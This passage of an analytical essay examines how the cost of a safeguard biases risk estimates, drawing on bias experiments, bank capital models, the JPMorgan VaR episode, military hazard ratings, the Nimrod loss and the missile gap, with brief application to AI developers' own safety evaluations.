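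The model's weak point is the initial choice of belief. A worker who can calculate the best belief must already know the true risk, and it isn't obvious how anyone could then forget it. The model is more plausible as a description of gradual habits, such as avoiding unpleasant news. If the price of a safeguard fell, an assessor who had lied to stay below a threshold could still act on the truth, but a worker who had chosen to feel safe might not look at the price.

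### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* notes that people often propose disclosure as a solution. Disclosure backfired in an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive. Participants who were told of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and guessed less accurately than those who were not told.

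There are two likely explanations. Advisers who expect people to discount their figures may inflate them to compensate, and advisers who have given a warning may feel freer to pursue their own interest. Also, readers who know that a conflict exists still don't know how large a correction to make. Readers in Kartik's model can make that correction, unlike the people looking at the coin jar.

In the experiment, advisers deliberately exaggerated to mislead people they would probably never meet. An AI developer has a reputation to protect, and readers of its risk assessment already know who wrote it. Also disclosing the company's financial interest in the result would probably change little in either direction.

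### Expert teams and deliberate bias

Most participants in these experiments were students or paid volunteers who worked alone for an hour or so. At an AI developer, teams work for months with written procedures, thresholds set in advance and colleagues who criticise drafts. Such procedures could correct one person's bias, or spread it if everyone answers to the same executive. A team that designs its own tests also has more opportunities to favour a result than a student with 27 fixed pages. None of the experiments tested such a team or had participants estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe.

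Expertise alone doesn't appear to protect people from biased judgment. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), a study of trial lawyers and students, only participants with long experience in their roles were too optimistic about the likely result. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflicts of Interest* describes research that found motivated bias in how professionals, including financial planners, judged policies meant to regulate them. This is a reason for caution when developers write their own safety frameworks, although the research concerns opinions of rules rather than estimates of danger.

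The choice of remedy depends heavily on whether the bias is deliberate. Penalties can deter deliberate lies, and a colleague or an old email may expose them. Someone who sincerely believes the low figure has no lie to hide and expects to pass any audit. Larger penalties might make that person more careful, but the small rewards for accuracy in Moore and colleagues' experiments did not remove the bias.

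Warnings don't seem to help either. Babcock and colleagues report that participants who learned about the bias expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Among 49 pairs of business students, the average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guesses was $21,783 without the exercise and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs who settled rose from 65% to 96%. But the benefit may be less dependable than this. In Scientific American's *A fun DIY science goodie*, Loewenstein recalls that the exercise helped only a bit and that writing an essay from the other side's point of view didn't work. The bias also persisted in Spamann's law students after a simple intervention.

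An AI developer could ask its evaluators to write the strongest case that a model has crossed a threshold before they decide that it has not. This might help an evaluator who has overlooked part of the evidence, but not one who already knows that case and wants to hide it. The company could also have evaluators record an estimate before they learn what a high rating would require the company to do, much as some participants in the lawsuit experiment guessed the award before they learned which side they were on. That would be difficult under current safety frameworks, because developers publish the consequences of each threshold in advance.

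## Corporate risk functions: bank models, aircraft hazards and a tsunami estimate

The experiments on lawsuits and climate policy left open whether a more expensive remedy increases the bias. Banks provide better evidence because they estimate their own risks, a higher estimate costs them money, and the cost varies between banks.

The cost comes from capital requirements. A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in or left in, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose money. Regulators require more capital for riskier assets. Under Basel II, an international standard that Germany adopted in 2007, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and needs capital equal to at least 8% of the result. The standard weight for an unsecured loan to an unrated company is 100%, so a €100 million loan of this kind requires at least €8 million of capital.

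Large banks may instead use their own models, if supervisors approve them. These models estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts this probability into a risk weight. A borrower with a 0.38% chance of default has a risk weight of about 65%, which reduces the required capital to €5.2 million. Capital is the safeguard here, and the default probability is the risk estimate.

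### The same borrower, rated twice

German banks moved to the new system in stages, which created something close to an experiment. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 banks, out of 1,603, that chose to use their own models. Each bank transferred one loan portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. During the transition, it estimated default probabilities for all these portfolios, but the estimates determined capital requirements only for those already transferred.

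A company that borrowed from two of these banks might therefore be in a transferred portfolio at one and an untransferred portfolio at the other. Both banks were estimating the same risk of default, because loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29% lower in portfolios where they determined how much capital the bank needed. If the typical estimate of 0.38% was too low by that much, a €100 million loan needed about €5.9 to €6.1 million of capital instead of €5.2 million.

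The lower estimates were also less accurate. In every year from 2008 to 2012, borrowers in the transferred portfolios defaulted more often than the banks had estimated. In the other portfolios, the estimates were about right in the first year and slightly too high after that, so the same banks could evidently produce reasonable estimates when these didn't affect how much capital they had to hold.

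Interest rates suggest that the banks knew about the extra risk. They charged an average of 8.8% on the loans in transferred portfolios and 7.9% on the others, and the difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same period. A bank that considered a borrower safer would normally charge it less. But the evidence on interest rates is weaker than the evidence on defaults. The researchers had to estimate the rates from repayment patterns and companies' total interest payments, and could do so for only 11,759 yearly observations of loans. A high rate can also reflect weak competition, and a loan officer may have known about a danger that the employee who reported the default probability did not.

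Behn and colleagues then looked only at transferred loans, where every estimate affected capital but some affected it more than others. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small reduction in their default probability saves the most capital. The table divides the loans into four groups with equal numbers of loans.

| Default probability reported by the bank | Actual defaults compared with the reported probability | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending | Capital required if banks had used actual default rates |
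|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Some of this pattern would appear even if the banks had been honest, because any group of loans chosen for its low estimates will include some that were too low by accident. But the group with the highest estimates should then include many that were too high by accident, so its borrowers should have defaulted less often than predicted, and they defaulted more often. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the banks needed for the unsecured part of these loans.

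Banks with less capital also reported lower probabilities for the same company than banks with more. This result is the most relevant to mitigation-cost bias, because banks already short of capital have the hardest time raising more. Among the quarter of loans made by the best-capitalised banks, the underestimation disappeared and even reversed. The larger banks in the group understated risk less than the smaller ones, although they had more money to spend on reducing their capital requirements.

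The banks do not appear to have rewritten their old ratings. The default probabilities they assigned to existing borrowers didn't change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new system. But their estimates for loans granted in the year after the reform understated the 2009 default rate by about 0.8 percentage points more than their estimates for loans granted in the year before it, and the 2010 rate by about one point more. Loans outside the new system showed no such difference.

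One possible explanation is that bankers left out unfavourable impressions, for instance of a company's management. That would lower an estimate without changing the approved model, and a supervisor would struggle to detect it. Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud. A banker could have left out an impression deliberately, or could sincerely have thought it too vague to count.

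### Trading losses and the penalty for underestimating them

Banks can check their estimates of trading risk against profits and losses every day, whereas a loan may take years to go bad. They express trading risk as value at risk (VaR), a loss that they expect to exceed only rarely. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that, which is called a breach, on one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce 0.63 breaches per quarter on average. If the bank takes more risk, its reported VaR should rise so that the expected number of breaches stays the same.

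*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted breaches at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Across 497 quarterly observations of individual banks, the average was 0.54 breaches per quarter. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. This figure controls for lasting differences between banks and for market conditions that affected all of them at once.

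Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank in this position understated its VaR by roughly 20%. If daily results follow a bell curve, an understatement of that size roughly triples the number of breaches. The true 99% VaR lies 2.33 standard deviations below the average result, and losses exceed it on 1% of days. A figure 20% lower lies only 1.86 standard deviations below the average, and losses exceed it on about 3.1% of days, or about two breaches a quarter.

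Regulators use these breaches to check the models, a procedure called backtesting. They count a bank's breaches over the past year and use the count to place the bank in one of three zones. The capital requirement for trading is the bank's ten-day VaR times a multiplier that depends on the zone.

| Breaches in the past year | Zone | Multiplier | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | None |
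| 5 to 9 | Yellow | Between 3 and 4 | The bank has to show that its model is sound and may have to supply more data |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | Regulators consider the model inaccurate and can suspend it in extreme cases |

A bank with a true ten-day VaR of $300 million needs $900 million of capital if it reports that figure. If it reports 20% less, it needs only $720 million, an immediate saving of $180 million. If it later reached the Red zone while still reporting the lower figure, it would need $960 million, just $60 million more than if it had reported the true figure from the start. If it also had to correct the figure, it would need $1.2 billion. But the penalty comes months later and may never come, since calm markets produce few breaches even when a model is wrong. By then the bank may also find it easier to raise money. For a bank that is short of capital, understating the risk can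 therefore be an attractive way to delay raising more.

The boundary between Green and Yellow provides another test. A bank with three breaches in the past three quarters could expect to stay in the Green zone after one more normal quarter, so it had a reason to report cautiously to avoid further breaches. A bank with four or more would probably face the extra scrutiny anyway. Banks with no more than three breaches averaged 0.28 in the next quarter, while those with four to eight averaged 2.38. When Begley and colleagues looked only at banks with two to seven breaches, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48.

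They argue that the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change abruptly at the boundary. That is reasonable when comparing banks with three breaches to banks with four, but a bank with seven may well have a worse model than a bank with two. Only 24 of the 445 observations in this test were in the upper group, too few for a much narrower comparison. Their case is stronger because low equity had a larger effect in the upper group than in the lower one, which a bad model would not by itself explain.

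On average, banks understated their trading risk only during the financial crisis. From 2002 to 2006 they averaged 0.09 breaches a quarter against an expected 0.63, so their estimates were mostly too high. The average rose to 1.52 in the crisis years of 2007 to 2009 and fell to 0.15 afterwards. The link between low equity and breaches was also strongest under stress. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, equity one standard deviation lower went with 4.35 additional breaches. The link was also stronger at banks with big trading operations and at those whose share price had recently fallen. These patterns fit a bias that grows with the price of the safeguard, since new capital is most expensive in a crisis. They count against the simpler idea that anyone who pays for a safeguard will always understate the risk.

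### Shared loans and the choice of a model

American data show a similar pattern in syndicated lending, where a group of banks each provide a share of a large loan. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that within a syndicate, banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates to regulators. An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covers 15 banks from 2010 to 2013 and compares each bank's estimate of a loan's default probability with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

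A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported default probabilities about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical 0.7%. These comparisons don't show which banks were right, because they measure each bank's estimates against other banks' estimates rather than against later defaults, which the German study used.

The gap between banks with more and less capital was smaller when the borrower was a public company. Outsiders know more about public companies, and banks have less room for judgement when rating them. This fits the idea that bankers in Germany left out unfavourable impressions, since the assessment of a private company's prospects there would also have depended more on the rater's opinion.

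Banks have considerable freedom to choose the model itself when they measure trading risk. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) collects details of these choices from banks' own reports. An earlier draft covers 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 and examines three decisions.

A bank can simulate future markets by replaying past days or by using the Monte Carlo method, which generates many random scenarios. Banks that used Monte Carlo reported a VaR about 10% higher. Banks must also state their possible loss over ten days, which they can model directly or estimate by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.2. Multiplying gave results about 13% higher. Regulators require at least one year of market data, and banks that used more than the minimum reported a VaR about 50% higher. The first two figures are the draft's most cautious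 estimates. The third is less reliable because hardly any bank changed how much data it used, so the comparison is between different banks.

On average, banks with little equity were 30% less likely to choose the option that produced the higher figure. The choice had no economically significant effect on their chance of a backtesting penalty. A typical bank had so few breaches that it could adopt a looser model and stay in the Green zone. These banks illustrate the inductive risks that Douglas found in the choice of a method. Each choice is permitted and defensible, so a reviewer who saw only one bank's model would have no reason to object.

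A model that looks more cautious is not always more accurate. Banks that used more than a year of data had about 38% more breaches despite their higher VaR, mostly because of 2008 and 2009, when a long history of calm markets was a poor guide. A bank could therefore have had a sound reason to replace such a model with one based on recent data. But the 2026 paper found that banks with a less conservative simulation method reported less market risk while their actual market risk was higher, which greater accuracy cannot explain.

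Supervision seems to make a difference, as weak and strong banks used more similar models in countries with more supervisors per bank. The draft also identifies 252 broader model changes that supervisors approved, of which about 60% lowered capital requirements. Banks with little equity were 12 to 14% less likely to adopt an approved change to a stricter model, but no more likely than others to adopt an approved change to a looser one. They may have applied for looser models more often and had some applications rejected, but this is a guess because the researchers did not see rejected applications.

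### Poor models, optimistic lenders and attitudes to risk

**Poor modelling** would normally produce errors in both directions. It could explain these results only if a bank's modelling got worse just when its capital ran short. That could happen in a crisis, because the banks with the worst models might also lose the most money. Begley and colleagues doubt that banks which regularly update their models would be surprised quarter after quarter, but their evidence does not entirely rule this out. The explanation fits Germany less well. Supervisors there approved the better models first, and these were better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, but the probabilities they gave were still too low.

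Selection could bias the risk estimates a regulator receives even if cost influences none of them. Three banks might honestly estimate a company's chance of default at 0.8%, 1% and 1.2% when the true figure is 1%. The first bank needs the least capital for the loan, so it can offer the best terms and will probably make the loan. The official record then contains only its estimate, which is a fifth too low. Economists call this the winner's curse. As a result, the regulator receives figures that are systematically too low, and the banking system ends up with too little capital.

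Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened in some cases, but their evidence on interest rates counts against it as the main explanation, because a bank that won a loan through optimism should have charged less than its rivals, not more. Plosser and Santos looked separately at the banks that arrange syndicated loans. These banks take part for the fees and the relationship with the borrower, so they are unlikely to pick loans because their own risk estimate is unusually low. The link between low capital and low estimates was even stronger among them.

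A bank may also be relaxed about risk in general, and so hold little capital and give low estimates without either causing the other. Plosser and Santos therefore followed the same banks over time and found that a bank's estimates fell relative to its peers' when its capital ratio fell, which a lasting attitude to risk can't explain. Banks with less capital also reported estimates that were less closely related to the interest rates they charged, which suggests that they priced loans using information they had left out of their reports. Only eight banks had enough loans for that comparison.

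Rigid rules might also explain the bias. A German bank could not freely change a model once supervisors had approved it, but it could adjust its interest rates whenever it learned something new. If rigidity were the problem, banks with more discretion should have estimated risk more accurately. Some banks were allowed to estimate their likely losses after a default as well as its probability, and they had lower risk weights than the more restricted banks despite higher losses. But their estimates of default probability alone were less biased than the restricted banks' in three of the five years. Banks may have understated whichever number was hardest to check, but this comparison is too rough to establish that.

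The studies differ on which borrowers' estimates were affected most. In Germany, the understatement was proportionally largest for the safest borrowers, which Behn and colleagues attribute to the formula's steepness at low probabilities. In the United States, low capital had the largest effect on estimates for risky borrowers. Plosser and Santos attribute this to the same formula, since a bank has to reduce a high probability by more to save a given amount of capital. The two findings may be compatible, because one measures proportions and the other percentage points. But if either pattern can count as a sign of the incentive, neither is strong evidence for it. The comparisons between banks with more and less capital are more convincing, because they all point the same way in two kinds of lending and in trading.

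These results make it likely that the cost of capital lowers banks' risk estimates, but they show less about what the people involved believed. The high interest rates are evidence of strategic under-reporting, while the choice among several defensible models could equally be motivated reasoning. Both may well occur in the same bank, where managers want a lower figure and analysts sincerely find reasons for one.

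### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012, the Chief Investment Office of the American bank JPMorgan Chase exceeded its VaR limit on four consecutive days because of a very large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. On 30 January the office switched to a new VaR model, which appeared to halve its VaR at once, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, an account of the bank's risk limits and models. The bank later discovered that it had implemented the new model incorrectly and went back to the old one. It lost at least $6.2 billion on the trades.

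The office could have ended the breach by reducing its positions, which would have meant giving up trades it wanted to keep. It could also have asked for a higher limit, but that would have meant openly deciding to accept more risk. Changing the model lowers the estimate and leaves the limit unchanged, so the office seems to have become safer.

Common Dreams' *Report Reveals JP Morgan Lying Scheming Rogue Trader Quelle Surprise* (2013) quotes a US Senate subcommittee's report on the losses, which found that traders, risk staff and analysts at the office frequently attacked the accuracy of the risk measures and proposed changes that would lower the results. Analysts had concluded that the old VaR model overstated the risk, and the office "hurriedly adopted" another while it was still in breach of a risk limit. The bank had largely ignored earlier breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

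This was hasty by the bank's own earlier standards. Lesley Daniels Webster, a former head of market risk at JPMorgan, said in Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012) that the bank usually ran a new model alongside the old one for about three months before using it. Such a trial gives staff time to investigate why two models' estimates for the same portfolio differ by half.

JPMorgan's task force blamed operational errors in the new model for masking the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. This is compatible with the Senate's account, because the errors could explain why the figure fell so far but not why the office wanted a new model that month. The analysts may also have sincerely believed that the old model was too conservative, since banks' models often had been in calmer years.

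The timing and the staff's proposals are strong evidence that the limit influenced the choice of model. Connecting the limit to the errors requires a further inference. Staff may have checked the new model less carefully because they welcomed its result. Some risk managers also did not feel independent enough to challenge the office. Either could have let an accidental mistake go uncorrected.

### Aircraft hazards and a tsunami estimate

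A bank can compare its VaR with the next day's losses, but a manufacturer rating a rare aircraft failure has no such check, and neither does an electricity company estimating the largest wave likely to reach a nuclear plant. Their estimates depend more on assumptions, and two invented examples show where the cost of a safeguard could influence those estimates.

A flight-control system might rely on a single sensor that fails once in 100,000 flight-hours, after which the pilots have to take control. The system meets the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours only if pilots fail to recover at most once in 10,000 attempts. If the manufacturer estimates that pilots will fail more often, it has to add a second sensor, and perhaps require extra training that will make the aircraft less attractive to airlines.

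The manufacturer could ask 20 pilots to try the failure in a simulator. Even if pilots in general failed to recover 10% of the time, which is 1,000 times the permitted rate, there would be a 12% chance that all 20 succeeded. Because the test can't rule out such a high rate, the engineers have to assume how quickly an ordinary crew would recognise the problem, and they may know what a pessimistic assumption would cost.

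A company's promise to airlines that their pilots would need no new training would establish a motive. It wouldn't show that the engineers who rated the hazard acted on that motive, or even knew about the promise. Better evidence would be a document in which the engineers revised the assumed reaction time after learning what the rating would require. Assuming slower reactions for a similar failure whose rating didn't affect training would also suggest bias.

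The company could postpone accepting a tsunami estimate that would be expensive to act on, instead of lowering it. Suppose new calculations give a 1 in 500 chance each year of a wave that would flood the plant and do $100 billion of damage. A higher sea wall would prevent this and cost $500 million. The managers doubt the calculations and ask outside experts to spend three years reviewing them.

A review can be a sensible use of money. If there is a 30% chance that it will show the wall to be unnecessary, waiting saves an expected $150 million. But there is a 70% chance that the calculations are right, and in that case the expected damage is $200 million for each year of delay. Over three years, the delay therefore costs an expected $420 million, and the company should start building at once. If a flood would do only $20 billion of damage, the delay would cost $84 million and the review would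 be worth waiting for. (Both sums ignore interest and assume that the wall takes equally long to build either way.)

A company that waits when it should build has made a bad decision, but it has not necessarily lowered its risk estimate. That depends on the figure it reports during the review. If it tells the regulator that its best current estimate is a 1 in 500 chance of flooding and that experts are checking it, the regulator can order temporary protection, such as watertight doors for the emergency generators. If it keeps reporting the older, lower wave height until the review is finished, the official estimate stays too low for three years without anyone having changed it.

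Asking for a review is weak evidence of bias, because careful engineers do it too. The evidence would be stronger if the company had accepted earlier, reassuring calculations without a review, or if it set no deadline for the experts. A flood during the review would add very little evidence of bias, because the managers' reasons for waiting would have been the same without it.

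## Defence procurement: hazard ratings, urgent requests and threat estimates

Armed forces also have to rate rare and disastrous failures, and in the United States the rating determines who must approve the risk. Engineers on American weapons programmes use a standard called MIL-STD-882E to rate each hazard as High, Serious, Medium or Low. The Pentagon's 2013 rule, quoted in slides from NDIA (2014), a defence industry association, requires an official to formally accept the risk before anyone is exposed to a known hazard. The programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks, a programme executive officer must accept Serious ones, and the acquisition executive of the whole service must accept High ones.

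The level depends on how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. NDIA reproduces the matrix:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

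The line between Serious and Medium matters most to a programme manager, who answers for cost and schedule, because the manager can accept a risk alone if it is rated Medium or lower. If the rating is Serious or higher, a representative of the equipment's future users also has to agree, according to NDIA.

Suppose a programme calls a failure improbable if it happens less than once in a million flight-hours. Its engineers estimate that a cracked gear will destroy an aircraft 1.1 times per million hours. That makes the hazard Serious, and the manager has to take it to people who may object or ask for an expensive repair. At 0.9, the hazard would be Medium. A fleet flying 50,000 hours a year would lose an aircraft this way about every 18 years at the higher rate and every 22 years at the lower one, so its accident record would almost never show which figure was right.

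This incentive has limits. A catastrophic hazard stays at Medium or above, however improbable it is, unless the designers eliminate it. Some managers may even prefer the higher rating, because a senior official then shares the blame for an accident and may find money for a repair. But the rule also discourages managers from looking for evidence that a risk is higher than they thought, because they would then have to ask for it to be accepted again. The text of the standard in AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document* requires this new acceptance if accidents or experience show that the risk is higher than officials had thought.

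Investigators could test ratings that fall just below the threshold by pooling hazards. If ten catastrophic hazards were each rated just under one in a million per flight hour, a fleet that flew 500,000 hours should have at most about five accidents in total from these hazards. If the ratings were right, there would be only about a 0.5% chance of twelve or more.

### The V-22 Osprey

The US Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force fly the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. Four fatal Osprey accidents since 2022 have killed 20 service members, according to *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO also found 28 unresolved system risks rated Serious or Medium, with a median age of about nine years.

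The problem here looks more like slow repair than low ratings. Officials had identified these hazards and rated them at levels that called for attention, then left them unresolved. They told GAO that the solutions were costly and took years to engineer, and that the services had fleets of different sizes. Delay can be deadly even if the rating is accurate, because a hazard with a 2% chance each year of destroying an aircraft has about a 17% chance of doing so over nine years.

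The V-22 crash off the Japanese island of Yakushima in November 2023, which killed eight people, fits the same pattern. Engineering reports suggested that a gear had probably cracked at a flaw in its metal. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, reported that internal risk assessments showed the Naval Air Systems Command had known about the danger of such flaws for over a decade. The command's review, also released in December 2025, found that V-22 risks were often identified but "not actively worked to closure", as quoted by The Air Current.

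The main findings of the two reviews neither show nor rule out that officials understated risk ratings to keep them below a threshold. To find out, an investigator would need the engineers' original probabilities and any later revisions. In USAFE's *NAVAIR releases V-22 comprehensive review findings*, the command reaffirmed that the aircraft was airworthy under existing controls but also promised "clear risk thresholds". If the old thresholds were unclear, managers may have had room to interpret them favourably.

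The acceptance rule may explain why the ratings stayed where they were, because officials have less reason to understate a risk when they can accept it without paying to remove it. A bank that reports a higher default probability has to hold more capital, whereas a programme with a hazard rated Serious needs a more senior signature and can then keep the aircraft flying while the repair waits.

### The Nimrod safety case

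On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry and wrote its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

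The Nimrod's safety case had recently given the Ministry of Defence a chance to find the danger. From 2002 the ministry required a safety case for military aircraft, a document that identifies and assesses potentially catastrophic hazards and sets out how to control them. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

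BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups, so the unfinished share was at least 40% but less than 70%. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ's staff approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and called the fire hazard "Tolerable".

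Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case was mostly paperwork. This assumption had "fatally undermined" the safety case process. A long record is only weak evidence about rare catastrophes. A fleet that averaged one fire per 100,000 hours would still have a 5% chance of flying 300,000 hours without one.

The record also didn't fully apply because the aircraft had been modified. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, and British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling system only in about 1989. When the project team assessed that hazard, about 15 years of the record were relevant to it. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

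Cost pressure affected the safety case mainly by drawing people's attention away from it. A defence review in 1998 had led to years of cuts and reorganisation, and the ministry's logistics organisation had to reduce its output costs by 20% in five years. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the inquiry's report, Haddon-Cave calls the resulting pressures and organisational failures "a significant causal factor" in the loss. The project team's leader concentrated on savings and change, and the head of its air vehicle section concentrated on negotiating support contracts, so both gave the safety case too little attention. The leader's formal responsibilities, issued in 2003, covered airworthiness in the last of 31 paragraphs.

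The ministry had also weakened the checks that might have caught the mistake. In 2000 it abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the Royal Air Force, which ended the regular reviews at which the chief engineer questioned officers about the safety of their fleets. Some people had considered full airworthiness audits a burden and thought ending them would save money. Later audits concentrated on procedures, and the Nimrod team did well in two of them, in 2004 and 2005.

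Haddon-Cave blamed both cost pressure and the assumption of safety. The assumption gave people a reason to accept a low rating without evidence, and cost pressure helps explain why so few of them had the time or inclination to question it. Two wars, the late arrival of a replacement aircraft and the number of reorganisations added to the strain. He concluded that the cuts and changes partly explained the individuals' failures but did not excuse them, and he rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety".

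These findings do not show mitigation-cost bias in the strict sense. The inquiry did not conclude that the team called the fire hazard "Tolerable" because new pipes would be expensive. The team would probably have missed the danger even if the repair had been cheap. The savings came from doing less assessment, and the mistake was to treat a hazard that nobody had properly examined as one that had been found to be small. BAE deliberately kept silent about unfinished work, which isn't quite the same as concealing a risk estimate it believed to be too low.

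### The request for mine-resistant vehicles

On 17 February 2005 a Marine Corps general in Iraq signed an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles. Their V-shaped hulls deflect a blast from below, while the flat bottom of a Humvee, the military's standard light vehicle, absorbs it. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) reports that a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in a mine-resistant vehicle than in an armoured Humvee.

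The command responsible for new equipment asked a working group to study the request. Its members discussed cost, maintenance, reliability and whether such heavy vehicles suited a force that has to move quickly. In the latest surviving version of its paper, the group recommended immediately buying a limited number. In June, however, the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with an armoured model, the M1114. The command stopped processing the request in August and never presented it to the council that could have approved a purchase. An information technology specialist closed the file in November 2006.

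Franz Gayl, a civilian Marine Corps official, argued in an internal study that cost was a driving factor in the delay. Fox News' *Pentagon inspector general to probe delay in mine resistant vehicle deliveries* reports his charge that officials saw the vehicles, which cost up to $1 million each, as a financial threat to lighter vehicles still in development. The inspector general confirmed that cost was among the subjects discussed but attributed the halt to the Humvee decision. The head of the Marine Corps said he had not meant that decision to stop the request, and the general in charge of combat development said he had told staff to keep working on the request. The inspector general found no criminal negligence.

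Someone who estimated the threat correctly could still have preferred Humvees. The plan was to buy 1,809 armoured Humvees for about $415 million, which would have paid for only about 415 mine-resistant vehicles at $1 million each. Suppose that without either purchase there would be 100 casualties a year, spread evenly across the fleet, and that an armoured Humvee cuts the danger to a half and a mine-resistant vehicle cuts it to an eighth. Casualties would fall to 50 with Humvees for everyone, but only to about 80 with mine-resistant vehicles for 23% of the fleet.

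Once the Humvees were in place, the next question was whether to replace 1,169 of them. On the same assumptions, replacing them would reduce casualties from 50 to about 26 a year and cost up to $1.17 billion. Whether officials approved or rejected the purchase, they would have had to decide openly how much they were willing to pay to protect the crews. The council never faced that choice because the command did not act.

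There is less evidence that officials lowered their estimate of the threat. The Pentagon had known about the danger of mines, and about vehicles that resisted them, before the insurgency in Iraq began in 2003. The request repeated the warning, and the Department of Defense Inspector General does not report that anyone responded by forecasting fewer attacks. The optimistic claim was about the remedy. In June 2005 the general responsible for logistics told colleagues that the armoured Humvee was the best available and most survivable option. The commander of Marine forces in the Pacific replied that the Marines needed more than Humvees, because mine-resistant models were coming into use. A claim that a cheaper safeguard works well is also an estimate of residual risk, and this one was too optimistic if it meant that nothing safer existed. It was easier to defend if it meant that nothing safer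 was available in such numbers, because the M1114, an armoured Humvee, was already in production.

The general who had signed the request told the auditors that the armoured Humvee had met the threat at the time and that he had expected the new vehicles within two to five years, but the request described an immediate need and gave it the highest priority. He may have remembered his intentions correctly, but the 2005 document is better evidence of what he told the command. Insurgents did use more mines under vehicles from the summer of 2006. In May 2007 the defence secretary made mine-resistant vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, and by July 2008 the approved total was 15,838 vehicles.

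### The missile gap

An armed service can gain from a high estimate when the danger comes from an enemy. From about 1957 to 1961, many Americans feared a "missile gap", believing that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles faster than the United States. The US Air Force estimated more Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did, and it operated the bombers and land-based missiles that the government was likely to buy in response. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet force was much smaller than the Air Force had estimated, and the United States was ahead.

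The services had much the same intelligence, but it was uncertain enough for them to interpret it differently. Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. If photographs covered a fifth of the places where missiles might be, the chance of missing every launch site would be 51% for three sites scattered at random, 11% for ten and about 1 in 70,000 for 50. Finding no missiles would therefore be strong evidence against a very large force, but an analyst who thought the Soviets had hidden their missiles where the planes did not fly could still believe that such a force existed.

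Air Force officers also had an honest reason for caution. If they underestimated the number of missiles, a surprise attack might destroy their bombers on the ground, whereas overestimating it would mostly waste money. That is a good reason to prepare for a larger force than the evidence suggests, but not to raise the estimate itself.

The Army and Navy had a reason to keep the Soviet total low, because money for bombers and land-based missiles could come out of their budgets. Their estimates were closer to the truth, but that could be partly because low estimates served their interests. This explanation fits the Navy less well, because it was building submarines that carried nuclear missiles and could have used a large Soviet threat to ask for more. Perhaps the Navy feared it would lose more money to the Air Force than it would gain, or perhaps its analysts read the evidence better.

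### What predicts the direction of error

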